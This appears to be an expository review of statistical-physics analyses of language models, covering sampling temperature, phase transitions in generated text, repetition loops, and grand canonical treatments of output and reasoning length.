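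In the revised version of the argument, Gamal Eldin distinguishes uncertainty that describes a system's errors from uncertainty that regulates the system by changing its state or energy use. When a model's weights are fixed, its entropy does not change them or the energy used per step. But models that reason before answering often write more on harder problems, and so use more energy. Gamal Eldin calls this the strongest objection, and replies that the model takes more steps but uses the same energy for each, and that the weights still do not change. Whether this counts as regulation depends on whether the system's state includes the text written so far. Gamal Eldin leaves the question open, and nobody has measured the energy per answer in these experiments.

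Balani and Panda also argue that a system can propose a truly new scientific principle only if its errors have a rising physical cost. Their example is Max Planck, who in 1900 introduced the idea that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete amounts. Classical theory implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy, and they hold that this cost forced Planck to abandon the theory. But they treat the energy a theory predicts as if it were energy the theorist had to supply. A program can detect an infinite result without using extra power. The history is also doubtful, since Planck was responding mainly to new measurements of long-wave radiation, and physicists began to speak of an "ultraviolet catastrophe" only about a decade later. Balani and Panda propose tests of their criterion but have not run them.

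## Phase transitions in generated text

Temperature affects what kind of text a model writes as well as how often it is right. At a low T, a plain language model often repeats one sentence until it reaches its length limit, and at a high T it strings together unrelated words. Readable text comes from the settings in between. Similarly, a magnet's spins line up when it is cold and point in random directions when it is hot, and the change happens at a definite temperature. Several physicists have therefore asked whether text also has phases with a true transition between them, or just changes gradually. A transition in the strict sense needs an infinite system. For text the natural limit is infinite length, so the sign of a transition would be a change that gets sharper as the texts get longer.

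### Correlations near T = 1

The most detailed case for a transition comes from Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models, mainly the version with 160 million parameters. It wrote 10,000 or more texts at each temperature, and a program replaced every word with one of 18 part-of-speech tags. They then measured how much a proper noun at one position raises the chance of another one Δ positions later:

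C(Δ) = P(both positions are proper nouns) − P(the first is) · P(the second is).

In a magnet, correlations of this kind level off at a positive value below the transition temperature, decay exponentially above it, and follow a power law exactly at it. Correlations in the texts, which were 1,024 tags long, behaved similarly. They levelled off at T = 0.4 and fell roughly as Δ^(−0.2), a power law, at T = 1. At T = 1.6 they fell clearly faster, but it was unclear from the data whether the decay was exponential.

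To see the effect of length, Nakaishi and colleagues added up the correlations over all pairs of positions and divided by the length N. This integrated correlation equals N·Var(m), where m is the share of proper nouns in a text. If every tag is independently a proper noun with probability 0.2, the integrated correlation is 0.16 at any length. If the probability is instead 0.1 in half the texts and 0.3 in the other half, it is 0.15 + 0.01N, which is 1.4 for 128 tags and 10.4 for 1,024. The measured value grew in proportion to N below about T = 1 and levelled off above it.

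Linear growth therefore means that texts differ from one another in some lasting way. Repetition produces such differences. At T = 0.6, the frequency spectrum of the tags had many sharp peaks, as expected from repeating texts, and the number of peaks grew with N. But a model that sometimes writes lists of names and sometimes essays would also show linear growth, even if its texts never repeated themselves.

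The effect arises during training. The integrated correlation hardly depended on T after 0 or 16 training steps, and it began to grow with N at step 128 of 143,000. The model then mostly repeated single words, as in "the the the", until the many-peaked repetition appeared at around step 1,000. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, as did models of five other languages.

Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that natural language itself is critical, meaning that it lies at the boundary between a repetitive phase and an incomprehensible one. Part of their evidence is that the model predicts real text best at T = 1, close to the transition. This is weak evidence, because training minimises the prediction error at T = 1, so a well-trained model should do best near there with or without a transition. However, the correlations also change character at about the same temperature,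 and this does need explaining. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, also found a change from ordered to disordered text between T = 0.7 and T = 1, at about the same temperature for different models. In this range, correlations followed a power law over distances of up to 2,000 words.

### Negative heat capacity

Temperature could change many properties of generated text besides the correlations between tags. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) used a method that does not require choosing a property in advance. They had the 70-million-parameter Pythia model continue a single prompt by ten tokens, 20,480 times at each temperature. For each temperature T, they then estimated how well an ideal classifier could tell texts generated just below T from texts generated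 just above it. This measure peaked near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. They describe the text as frozen below the first peak, sensible between the two, and random above the second.

They also calculated a heat capacity, using −log p(text) at T = 1 as the energy. The heat capacity was negative at some low temperatures, meaning that cooling the sampler made its texts less probable on average.

A canonical ensemble cannot do this. Its heat capacity, Var(E)/T², is never negative, and there is also a proof that needs no calculus. Take two temperatures, T₁ < T₂, and let U₁ and H₁ be the mean energy and entropy of the Boltzmann distribution at T₁, and U₂ and H₂ those at T₂. Each distribution has the lowest possible free energy at its own temperature, so

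U₁ − T₁H₁ ≤ U₂ − T₁H₂ and U₂ − T₂H₂ ≤ U₁ − T₂H₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (T₂ − T₁)(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the warmer distribution has at least as much entropy. The first inequality then gives U₂ − U₁ ≥ T₁(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the warmer distribution also has at least as much mean energy. This holds for sudden jumps as well as smooth changes, so the mean energy of a canonical ensemble cannot fall on heating, even at a phase transition.

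The proof fails for ordinary text generation because sampling token by token does not minimise the free energy of whole texts. Arnold and colleagues give the same explanation. The negative value is therefore a sign that the sampler is not canonical, and it is not evidence for or against a transition. Negative heat capacities do occur in nature, for example in stars, which get hotter as they lose energy, but stars are not in equilibrium with a heat bath.

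Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, found negative values of a different origin. They had Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters write 1,024 tokens at various temperatures, starting from Wikipedia text. Up to sign, their energy for a text of L tokens is

Σ t_i · t_j / L, summed over all pairs of tokens,

where t_i is the vector that represents token i in the model. The energy is low when the vectors point in similar directions. In every model it rose with T up to about 1.2. Beyond that point it fell again in the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and did not in those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Sun and Haghighat interpret this as an ability that emerges with size, with only the large models able to recognise that their output is nonsense.

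This energy does not determine the sampling probabilities, and even in a true canonical ensemble the mean of such a quantity can fall as T rises, as accuracy sometimes does under power sampling. The interpretation is doubtful too. At a very high T the tokens are close to a uniform draw from the vocabulary, so the energy depends mainly on the average token vector, whatever the model might "recognise". The small Qwen2.5 models also use the same table of token vectors for reading text and for predicting it, while the large ones use two separate tables. That could shift the average vector, and the design changes between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

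### One transition or several?

The reported temperatures differ by up to a factor of 60. In a 2023 experiment on GPT-2, Sebastián Bahamondes found that the output becomes nearly deterministic below about T = 0.1.

| Source | Model | What changes | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Pythia, 70M | Distribution of ten-token continuations | 0.02 and 0.5 |
| Bahamondes | GPT-2 | Token correlations and vector statistics | 0.1 |
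| Mikhaylovskiy | Several | Word correlations | 0.7 to 1 |
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | Part-of-speech correlations | 1 |
| Sun and Haghighat | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | Similarity of token vectors | 1.2 |

The reported transition temperatures probably reflect at least two phenomena. The sampler starts to choose tokens other than the top one at the lowest values, 0.02 and 0.1, and the text loses coherence at values from 0.7 to 1.2. Nakaishi and colleagues also think Bahamondes observed something different from their own transition.

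The lowest value may not involve any collective behaviour. For a choice between two tokens whose logits differ by g, the heat capacity has a peak, called a Schottky anomaly, at T = 0.42g, around where the less likely token starts to have a substantial probability. A near tie with a difference of 0.05 would give a peak at T = 0.02. A thousand such independent choices produce a peak a thousand times as high but no narrower, so it never becomes a phase transition. Arnold and colleagues suggest this comparison for their peak at 0.5, which they call a crossover. They found a similar peak in a simple model that picks words by their overall frequency, with no interaction between words. The peaks also depended strongly on the prompt, and many prompts gave one near T = 1, one far below it, or both.

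Doubling both the logits and the temperature T leaves the output distribution unchanged, so a critical T means little unless something fixes the scale of the logits. Training a model only to predict text fixes that scale, which may be why several groups find critical values near 1. Post-training can change the scale, so these values need not apply to a chatbot.

### Power laws from a tree

Kühn and Rosenow (2026) showed in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* that the power law at T = 1 can occur without a transition, although it looks like strong evidence for criticality. They replaced the neural network with an artificial language whose grammar they knew exactly. One symbol at the root of a tree turns into two symbols, each of these into two more, and so on for ten generations, giving a text of 1,024 tokens. There are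 16 symbols, and random numbers drawn once at the start set the probability of each rule. Since the tree is fixed, a program can calculate the exact probability of each next token. Kühn and Rosenow rescaled these probabilities by a temperature, as a chatbot's sampler does, and generated 20 million texts at each temperature.

They then measured the mutual information between the last token and the token r places earlier, which is how much one reveals about the other. It followed a power law in r at every temperature they tested. A power law always fitted better than an exponential, but only slightly at the lowest temperatures, and at the highest ones as few as three distances remained above the noise. Raising T smoothly weakened the correlations and steepened the decay, with no plateau at low T and no clear change to exponential decay at high T.

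The shape of the tree explains the power law. Suppose there are only two symbols, +1 and −1, and a child tends to copy its parent, so that their correlation is q. Each further step along the branches multiplies the correlation by q. Two tokens that are r places apart typically have a common ancestor about log₂ r generations up, so the path from one to the other has 2·log₂ r steps, and their correlation is

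q^(2·log₂ r) = r^(−2·log₂(1/q)).

Exponential decay along the branches therefore becomes power-law decay along the text. For q = 0.9 and a distance of r = 1,024, the path has 20 steps and the correlation is 0.12. In a simple chain, where each token copies only the one before it, the correlation at that distance would be about 10^(−47).

If the copying follows a Boltzmann rule, q can be written as tanh(1/T) for a suitable coupling strength. The power-law exponent is then 0.11 at T = 0.5, 0.79 at T = 1 and 2.23 at T = 2. There is no special temperature, because q lies between 0 and 1 at every finite T above zero. Henry Lin and Max Tegmark described this mechanism for grammars in 2017. Kühn and Rosenow point out that the T in this formula belongs to the tree as a whole. A sampler's temperature acts on one token at a time, so the formula is only a possible explanation for their simulation results.

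A power law alone is therefore poor evidence that language sits at a critical point, since any text with nested structure could have one. The other evidence for a transition is that Pythia's correlations levelled off at T = 0.4, but the grammar's did not level off at any temperature. This may be because a language model becomes more likely to repeat a sentence each time the sentence appears, whereas the rules of the grammar stay the same. Kühn and Rosenow do not claim to rule out a transition in real language models.

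### The dispute over the random language model

An older dispute concerns the temperature of the grammar rather than that of the sampler. *Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2018; journal version 2019) studies grammars whose rules have random weights. Some rules turn one hidden symbol, comparable to "noun phrase", into two others, and other rules turn hidden symbols into words. A parameter ε sets how unequal the weights are. When ε is large, all rules are about equally likely and the text looks random. When ε is small, a few rules dominate and the text has structure. In simulations with 10 to 40 hidden symbols, the entropy of the text dropped steeply as ε fell. *Emergence of order in random languages* (De Giuli, 2019) describes this as a transition from a disordered to an ordered phase and solves the model for the disordered phase.

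Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021) argued against this claim in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*. They pointed out that the quantity De Giuli had used to detect order depends on how often each hidden symbol occurs. In the simplest case, where the tree grows forever, these frequencies are the solution of linear equations determined by the rule weights. The probability of drawing any given set of weights varies smoothly with ε, so the distribution of the frequencies does too. With finitely many symbols, there is therefore a crossover but no singularity. They argued, without a full proof, that the same holds for trees that stop growing. They left open the limit of infinitely many symbols, but doubted that it is very relevant to language, which expresses endless meanings with finite means.

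Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, found transitions in that limit. The trick is to let the number of symbols N grow while ε shrinks, so that x = ε·log N stays fixed. The main transition is at x = 1/8, and a short calculation shows where this number comes from. Each symbol has N² possible rules, whose weights are exp(X), with X Gaussian and of variance 1/(2ε). The average weight comes mainly from rules with X near 1/(2ε), and the expected number of these is about

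N² · exp(−1/(4ε)).

This number is large if x = ε·log N exceeds 1/8, and many rules then share the probability. Below 1/8 there are typically no such rules, and most of the probability goes to the few rules with the largest weights. The same effect occurs in the random energy model, a simple model of a glass. Two milder changes happen earlier as x falls. Neighbouring symbols become correlated at x = 1, and some symbols become more common than others at x = 1/2.

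Giorlandino and colleagues say that this settles the debate, and it does seem to reconcile the two sides. Nakaishi and Hukushima were right about every finite grammar, and De Giuli's steep curves were a blurred version of a real transition in the limit. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, explains that simulations approach the limit very slowly because only log N matters. For 40 symbols, x = 1/8 corresponds to ε = 0.034, and reducing ε tenfold at the same x would take 40^10 symbols.

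Grammars in which context affects how a symbol develops can behave differently. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports a transition in simulations of such a model, with power laws throughout the phase below the transition, not just at one point. But all these models vary the rules of a grammar, so none shows that changing a sampler's temperature causes a transition.

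### What a finite context window rules out

One can derive a limit for the sampler's temperature without any experiment. Suppose the model sees only the last w tokens, every token always has some chance of coming next, and the text never stops. The last w tokens then determine the probabilities of the next one, so generating text is a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. The chain has V^w states, where V is the size of the vocabulary.

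Let p_min be the smallest probability that the softmax gives to any token in any state. It is above zero for every T above zero. From any state the model can reach any other in exactly w steps, by writing out that state's tokens, and it does so with a probability of at least p_min^w. Now compare two runs that start from different texts. After w tokens, both distributions give at least p_min^w to each of the V^w states, so they have at least the amount

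δ = (V · p_min)^w

of their probability in common. Only the remaining 1 − δ can still depend on the starting text. The same happens over the next w tokens, and after k windows the two distributions differ by at most (1 − δ)^k. Correlations between tokens k windows apart cannot exceed this bound, so in the end they decay exponentially.

The long-run frequencies of the states also have no jumps or kinks as T varies, because they are the unique solution of finitely many linear equations whose coefficients vary smoothly with T. This is essentially why a one-dimensional magnet with short-range couplings has no phase transition above absolute zero.

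Under these assumptions, the plateau that Nakaishi and colleagues found at T = 0.4 must eventually end, and their integrated correlation must stop growing at some length. A fixed model cannot have a phase transition just because its texts become infinitely long.

The argument does not establish how long the correlations last. For a vocabulary of 50,000, a window of 2,048 tokens and a p_min of 10^(−10), the bound allows them to persist for more than 10^10,000 tokens. Even a tiny chain can look ordered. Suppose a model has two tokens and a window of one, and the logit for repeating the last token is 4 higher than the logit for switching. The correlation length is about 27 tokens at T = 1 and about 309,000 at T = 0.3, where the two ends of a 1,024-token text still have a correlation of 0.997. In texts of that length, a researcher would see rapid decay at T = 1 and a plateau at T = 0.3, although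 the chain has no phase transition at any temperature.

Texts of 1,024 tags also generally fit inside Pythia's window of 2,048 tokens, so in the experiments the context was still growing and the model could use all of it. The relevant limit may be one in which the window grows with the text, which the argument does not cover. One-dimensional magnets do have a phase transition if the couplings between distant spins fall off slowly enough, and attention can connect any two tokens in the window. The experiments so far do not test whether longer windows would sharpen the change near T = 1, because they vary the length of the text but not the window.

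### Escape from repetition loops

The low-temperature side of the picture can be studied without any infinite limit, by asking how long a repetition lasts. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, did this for GPT-2 and for Pythia models. As long as a model stays in a loop, it keeps writing text that is known in advance, so the logits at every step are fixed numbers. Let g be the gap between the logit of the token that continues the loop and the logit of some other token. If S is the sum of exp(−g/T) over all the other tokens, the probability of leaving at that step is S/(1 + S). At a low T the smallest gap dominates, and the probability of leaving during one cycle of the loop is about

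m · exp(−g_min/T),

where m is the number of exits that have the smallest gap. This has the form of the Arrhenius law in chemistry, under which the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the height of an energy barrier divided by the temperature. Here the logit gap is the barrier.

The law follows from the softmax formula, so the experiment could hardly have refuted it, but it did test whether the formula's low-temperature form is accurate at temperatures where loops break. Farid ran GPT-2 and the 160-million-parameter Pythia on 40 prompts, always choosing the most likely token. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically of just over 20 tokens. Fitting the escape probabilities to the Arrhenius form recovered the measured gaps with a median error of 6.9% for GPT-2 and 5.7% for Pythia.

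In GPT-2, the median gap that Farid measured was only 0.36 during a loop's second cycle, but it had reached 2.33 by cycle six and 3.63 by cycle twenty. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, so the barrier to leaving the loop rises as the loop continues.

Whether a loop can last forever depends on how the gap grows with each cycle. The chance of never leaving is the product of the chances of staying in each cycle, which is above zero only if the escape probabilities have a finite sum. If the gap grew by a constant b per cycle, the escape probability would shrink like exp(−b·c/T) with the cycle number c. The sum would be finite, so a loop could last forever at any T. If the gap grew like γ·log c, the escape probability would shrink like c^(−γ/T), which has a finite sum only for T below γ, so there would be a sharp temperature threshold at γ. If the gap levels off, the escape probability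 does too, so the sum is infinite and the model eventually leaves at every T above zero.

Farid found that the gaps of most loops level off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia, so no fixed temperature locks a loop permanently. The apparent critical temperature depends on how long one waits. With a gap of 4 and a single exit, half of all loops last beyond about 2,100 cycles at T = 0.5 and beyond about 15,000 at T = 0.4. The temperature at which half the loops survive falls roughly as 1/log N, where N is the number of cycles. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. Over 16 cycles, it rose with model size, from 0.43 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia to 0.64 for the 1-billion-parameter version.

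Because of this slow drift, two groups that study texts of different lengths can find different critical temperatures for the same process. Farid also sampled texts of 200 tokens and compared them with human writing, counting a text as repetitive or incoherent if it was more so than nearly all the human examples. GPT-2 wrote acceptable text 82% of the time at T = 0.8, but less than 25% of the time at 0.6 and at 0.9. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, also did best in a middle range on 18 school mathematics problems, reaching the answer in 61% of cases at T = 0.6, against 28% at 0.2 and 22% at 1.0. At T = 0.2 it kept rephrasing the same step, without getting into exact loops, until it had used up its 1,024 tokens.

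Raising the temperature when a loop begins did not work well as a remedy for repetition. At a base temperature of 0.3, it reduced the share of GPT-2's texts that ended in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The repeated sentences remain in the context and keep raising the probability of more repetition, regardless of how the next token is sampled.

Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so the model may never escape a loop. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p, and drops the rest. Suppose the token that continues a loop has a single rival, whose logit is 4.2 lower. At T = 1 the continuing token has probability 0.985, so with p = 0.9 the program keeps only that token. If this happens at every step of the cycle, the model repeats itself forever. Chen and Wang's *When Do Repetition Loops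 Lock?* (2026) calls such a loop locked, and shows that one can calculate exactly how long a loop survives under any sampler from the logits along the repetition. Plain temperature sampling never locks a loop, because every token keeps some probability. The finite-chain argument assumes this, so it no longer applies when top-p sampling drops tokens.

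## The grand canonical ensemble and outputs of variable size

A language model ends a text by producing a special end marker, which may come after three tokens or three thousand. The number of particles in an open container of gas also varies, because particles drift in and out. Physicists describe such a gas with the grand canonical ensemble, in which each particle multiplies the weight of a state by the fugacity z. The idea carries over to text if tokens stand for particles and a penalty per token for the chemical potential.

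### A price for each token

Suppose a model continues with probability 0.99 at every step and otherwise stops. It writes a text of N tokens with probability 0.01 · 0.99^N, and the mean length is 0.99/0.01 = 99. Multiplying the weight of each text by z^N gives

Ξ = Σ 0.01 · (0.99z)^N = 0.01/(1 − 0.99z),

and a mean length of 0.99z/(1 − 0.99z).

| Fugacity z | Ξ | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.092 | 8.2 |
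| 0.99 | 0.503 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 1.005 | 1.98 | 197 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 9,999 |
| 1/0.99 or more | infinite | none |

Because z = exp(−penalty/T), a fugacity of 0.99 at T = 1 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.01 per token. This small penalty roughly halves the mean length because it raises the chance of stopping at each step from 0.01 to 0.0199. At z = 1/0.99, the fugacity exactly offsets the weight lost with each extra token, so every length has the same total weight, the sum over lengths is infinite and no distribution exists. The sum is the same geometric series as for a single energy level that can hold any number of particles, here with an energy of about 0.01T.

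A program could apply the penalty while the model writes by subtracting 0.01 from the logit of every token except the end marker. This barely shortens the texts, since the odds of continuing fall only from 99 to 98.01, and so does the mean length. The full reweighting shortens them much more because it accounts for the penalty on everything likely to follow each token, as well as on the token itself. Token-level and sequence-level temperature differ for the same reason.

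The comparison with a gas is loose in two respects, the first of which is the size of the fluctuations. The number of particles in an open ideal gas has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean. For a litre of air, this is so small relative to the mean that setting the chemical potential in practice sets the number of molecules. Text lengths in the example have a mean of 99 and a standard deviation of 99.5. About one text in twenty has fewer than five tokens, and about one in twenty has 300 or more.

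Texts also differ from gases because swapping two words usually produces a different text, while swapping two identical particles does not produce a new state. The weight of a gas with N particles is therefore divided by N!, as in the formula that *Grand Canonical Generators* (Burger, Franke and colleagues, 2026) uses for real fluids. If every text over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens had equal weight apart from the factor z^N, the sum of (50,000z)^N over all lengths N would diverge once z reached 1/50,000. With the division by N!, the sum would be exp(50,000z), which is finite for every z.

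### Texts that never end

At z = 1, Ξ is the total probability that a model assigns to all finite texts, which is the probability that its text ends. In an autoregressive model this sum can't diverge, because it is at most 1. It is less than 1 if generation has a nonzero chance of never ending. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) calls a model tight if its texts end with probability one.

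In one of their examples, a model writes the letter a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. Once it writes a b, it can write only more b's, so it never stops. The finite texts have a total probability of 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3, and the other two-thirds goes to texts that never end. A model can produce endless texts even if the end marker has some probability at every step. A small recurrent network in the same paper stops with probability 0.5 at first, then 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on, and its texts end only 70.2% of the time.

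Generation ends with probability 1 exactly when the stopping probabilities, each averaged over the texts still unfinished at that step, add up to infinity or one of them equals 1. The same rule applies to Farid's loops, with leaving the loop in place of stopping.

If a model stops with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, these probabilities add up to infinity, so every text ends. The mean length is still infinite, because a text reaches n tokens with probability 1/(n + 1), and these probabilities also add up to infinity. Any fugacity above 1 makes Ξ diverge, but a penalty of 0.01 per token reduces the mean length from infinity to 2.8.

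Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Attention outputs are weighted averages, so the vectors inside the network stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes. The logit of the end marker therefore can't fall arbitrarily far below the others, and the chance of stopping never drops below some positive number. That number could be tiny, and a floor of one in a billion would guarantee only that the mean length is at most a billion tokens. The theorem also assumes that the program samples from the full softmax, so it doesn't cover a top-p sampler that keeps discarding the end marker.

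An energy-based model of whole texts can fail in the opposite way, with an infinite Ξ. Suppose developers train the model that continues with probability 0.99, using a reward of 0.02 per token and a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the original model. The fugacity is then about 1.02, above the limit of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The training objective has no maximum because longer texts always gain more reward than they lose in penalty, so the model would learn to write until it reached the program's length limit.

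Even when the sum converges, a fugacity can't always produce a desired mean length. Let the weight of a text of s tokens be s^(−4), for s of at least 1. The sum converges only up to z = 1, where the mean length reaches its maximum of 1.11, so no fugacity gives a mean of 1.4. Bialas, Burda and Johnston (2023), in *On Random Allocation Models in the Thermodynamic Limit*, describe what happens when the mean is fixed above the maximum, in a model that distributes balls among boxes. For text, if 1,000 texts had to share exactly 1,400 tokens, almost all would look as they do at z = 1, and one text would contain the remaining 290 or so tokens. Physicists call this condensation. With the total fixed, the fugacity has no effect, because it multiplies the weight of every allowed arrangement by the same factor, z^1400.

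### Reasoning as a sum over traces

Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Nicolini (2026), in *From zero-shot decoding to grand-canonical reasoning*, proposed in April 2026 to treat the chain as a hidden variable whose length varies, and so to describe it with the grand canonical ensemble. For a given prompt,

Ξ = Σ p₀(trace, answer) · exp((reward − μN)/T),

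where the sum covers all answers and all reasoning traces of every length N. Here p₀ is a reference model and T is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Without μ this is the partition function of ordinary post-training. Grouping the traces by length gives Ξ = Σ z^N Z_N with z = exp(−μ/T), and the mean number of reasoning tokens is

⟨N⟩ = z · d(log Ξ)/dz.

In the example with constant stopping probability, this derivative gives 0.99z/(1 − 0.99z), as before.

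Nicolini's μ is a penalty, so its sign is opposite to that of the chemical potential in physics, and a higher μ means fewer tokens. A penalty of 0.01 is a chemical potential of −0.01 in the usual convention. The fugacity has the same meaning in both conventions.

Nicolini proves two propositions. The first is that the lowest free energy attainable with traces of any length is no higher than the lowest attainable when the model must answer at once, with N = 0, because the distributions with N = 0 are a subset of those with any N. The second proposition concerns a single answer. Let Ξ(answer) be the part of Ξ that belongs to that answer, and call −T log Ξ(answer) its grand potential. Allowing reasoning adds only nonnegative terms to Ξ(answer), so the grand potential can't rise. It falls if at least one trace of one or more tokens leads to the answer with positive weight.

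Both proofs are correct, but neither implies that reasoning makes a model more accurate. The second proposition holds for wrong answers as well as right ones. For example, a question might have one right and one wrong answer, with T = 1 and no reward or cost. The reference model might give the right answer immediately with probability 0.06 and the wrong one with probability 0.04. The probability that it reasons first and then gives the right answer would be 0.30, and the probability that it reasons first and then gives the wrong one would be 0.60.

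| | Immediate answers only | All traces |
|---|---|---|
| Grand potential, right answer | 2.81 | 1.02 |
| Grand potential, wrong answer | 3.22 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the right answer | 60% | 36% |

Both potentials fall, and so does accuracy. If the traces led to the right answer with probability 0.60 and to the wrong one with probability 0.30, both potentials would still fall, but accuracy would rise to 66%. Nicolini also notes that reasoning helps only when it lowers the potential of the right answer by more than those of its competitors. Accuracy therefore depends entirely on p₀ and the reward, which the theorem does not constrain.

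The formalism does give a condition for when a length cost helps. Differentiating the probability of a right answer with respect to the cost μ gives

d(accuracy)/dμ = −Cov(correctness, N)/T,

by the same calculation that Tomihari and Sato used for power sampling. Charging for tokens raises accuracy only if right answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. If half the answers are right, with an average of 400 tokens against 600 for the wrong ones, the covariance is −50, so at T = 1 a cost of 0.001 per token would add roughly five percentage points.

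Nicolini also uses the picture to interpret self-consistency, which is majority voting over several sampled chains of thought. The probability p of an answer is a sum over all the traces that lead to it, and the share of K samples that reach the answer is an unbiased estimate of p with variance p(1 − p)/K. For p = 0.4 and 40 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.08. This description of voting is sound, but it holds for samples from any distribution. Nicolini acknowledges that real models do not sample from the ideal reweighted distribution.

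The reference probabilities of all finite texts add up to at most 1. If the reward has an upper limit and the penalty per token is zero or positive, Ξ is therefore at most exp(highest reward/T) and always converges. Nicolini suggests that uncontrolled looping corresponds to a divergent Ξ, but language models loop even though their probabilities are normalised, so divergence can't explain the looping.

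In a companion note, *Latent traces, not narrated ODEs*, Nicolini calls the grand canonical step a conjecture that the literature does not yet support directly. Nicolini also prefers to treat the trace as a hidden state that the text may only partly reveal, because a printed chain of thought may not match the computation that produced the answer. This caution is reasonable, but nobody can count the tokens of a hidden trace, and their number, N, is the quantity the theory was meant to predict.

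### What the name adds

The length of a text is a property of the text, like its vocabulary or its reward. A penalty per token, like a penalty per comma, therefore adds a term to the text's energy, and the result is an ordinary Boltzmann distribution over texts of all lengths.

In the physical grand canonical ensemble, a reservoir loses every particle that the system gains. Text generation has no such reservoir, since a longer answer to one user takes no tokens from anyone else's text. Jaynes's derivation still applies, because the distribution closest to the reference with a given mean reward and mean length has exactly the grand canonical form, but the modeler has to choose to fix the mean length.

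A shared token budget comes closest to a reservoir. *LACONIC* (2026) describes a training method that limits the average length over a whole collection of prompts, so that hard problems can use more tokens than easy ones. Suppose two questions share 1,000 tokens, and n tokens of reasoning give a chance of success of 1 − exp(−n/100) on the easy one and 1 − exp(−n/400) on the hard one. The best split is 311 tokens for the easy question and 689 for the hard one, which gives an average success of 89%, against 85% for an equal split. At the best split, one more token would add the same 0.00045 to either chance. This gain per token plays the part of the chemical potential, which is equal in two connected containers of gas.

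Burger and colleagues trained a neural network to generate fluids with a varying number of particles. It first draws the number N and then an arrangement of N particles. Because the effect of the chemical potential is known exactly, only the canonical partition functions Z_N have to be learned, and the network can be used at a new chemical potential without retraining. It reproduced how much methane a porous mineral takes up, though the method is reliable only for particle numbers that the training data cover. Nicolini's formula makes a similar prediction for text. The distribution of lengths at one chemical potential should determine the distribution at any other, after multiplying the probability of each length N by a factor of the form c^N and renormalizing. A stronger version of the theory would need a test of this prediction, which Nicolini does not report.

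Earlier writers compared text with matter more literally. *Text as Statistical Mechanics Object* (Koroutchev and Korutcheva, 2007) and *Thermodynamics of Information Retrieval* (Koroutchev, Shen and colleagues, 2009) treat the vocabulary of a language as a solid and a text as a liquid solution of words, which settle on the solid as molecules do. The energy of a word comes from how often it occurs in a large collection of books, and each word has its own partition function and "specific heat". The specific heat was much higher for keywords such as "topology" than for "the" and "are", which could help a search engine. The later paper calls the picture a metaphor, which is fair, since its energies are logarithms of measured frequencies. *Entropy, Thermodynamics and the Geometrization of the Language Model* (Wenzhe Yang, 2024) treats each sentence as a microstate and compares predicting the next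 word to the growth of a molecule.

### Length penalties in practice

Developers were controlling the length of outputs long before anyone described this in terms of fugacity. Machine translation programs used to search for the translation with the highest log-probability, which favours short translations because every added word lowers the total. Many programs added a fixed reward per word. With a reward of 0.6, a ten-word translation with a log-probability of −12 scores −6, while a six-word translation with a log-probability of −10 scores −6.4, so the program chooses the longer one. The reward is a chemical potential, with the sign physicists use, applied in a search for the single best state.

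The usual worry with reasoning models is that they write too much. One way to prevent this is to limit length during generation. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites the s1 model of 2025, whose "budget forcing" ends the reasoning when it reaches a limit. This restricts N directly, without a per-token penalty. Most recent work changes the training instead. The simplest version also sets a limit, as in *DLER* (2025), which gives zero reward to any response that exceeds a fixed length.

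A linear penalty is the true analogue of a chemical potential. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies its penalty coefficient as a Lagrange multiplier, and the chemical potential is also a Lagrange multiplier in Jaynes's derivation. But *LACONIC* warns that a linear penalty keeps pushing towards shorter outputs whenever the multiplier is positive, and can drive a model to extremely short responses.

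Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly below 1. The factor γ resembles a fugacity, but γ^K multiplies the reward, whereas z^N multiplies the probability weight. For γ near 1, each token lowers the reward for a correct answer by about 1 − γ, while wrong answers have no length penalty.

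They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers. How close γ must be depends on the policies in the set. If one policy succeeds 90% of the time with 1,000 tokens and another succeeds 80% of the time with 200, the more accurate one is better only when γ is above 0.99985.

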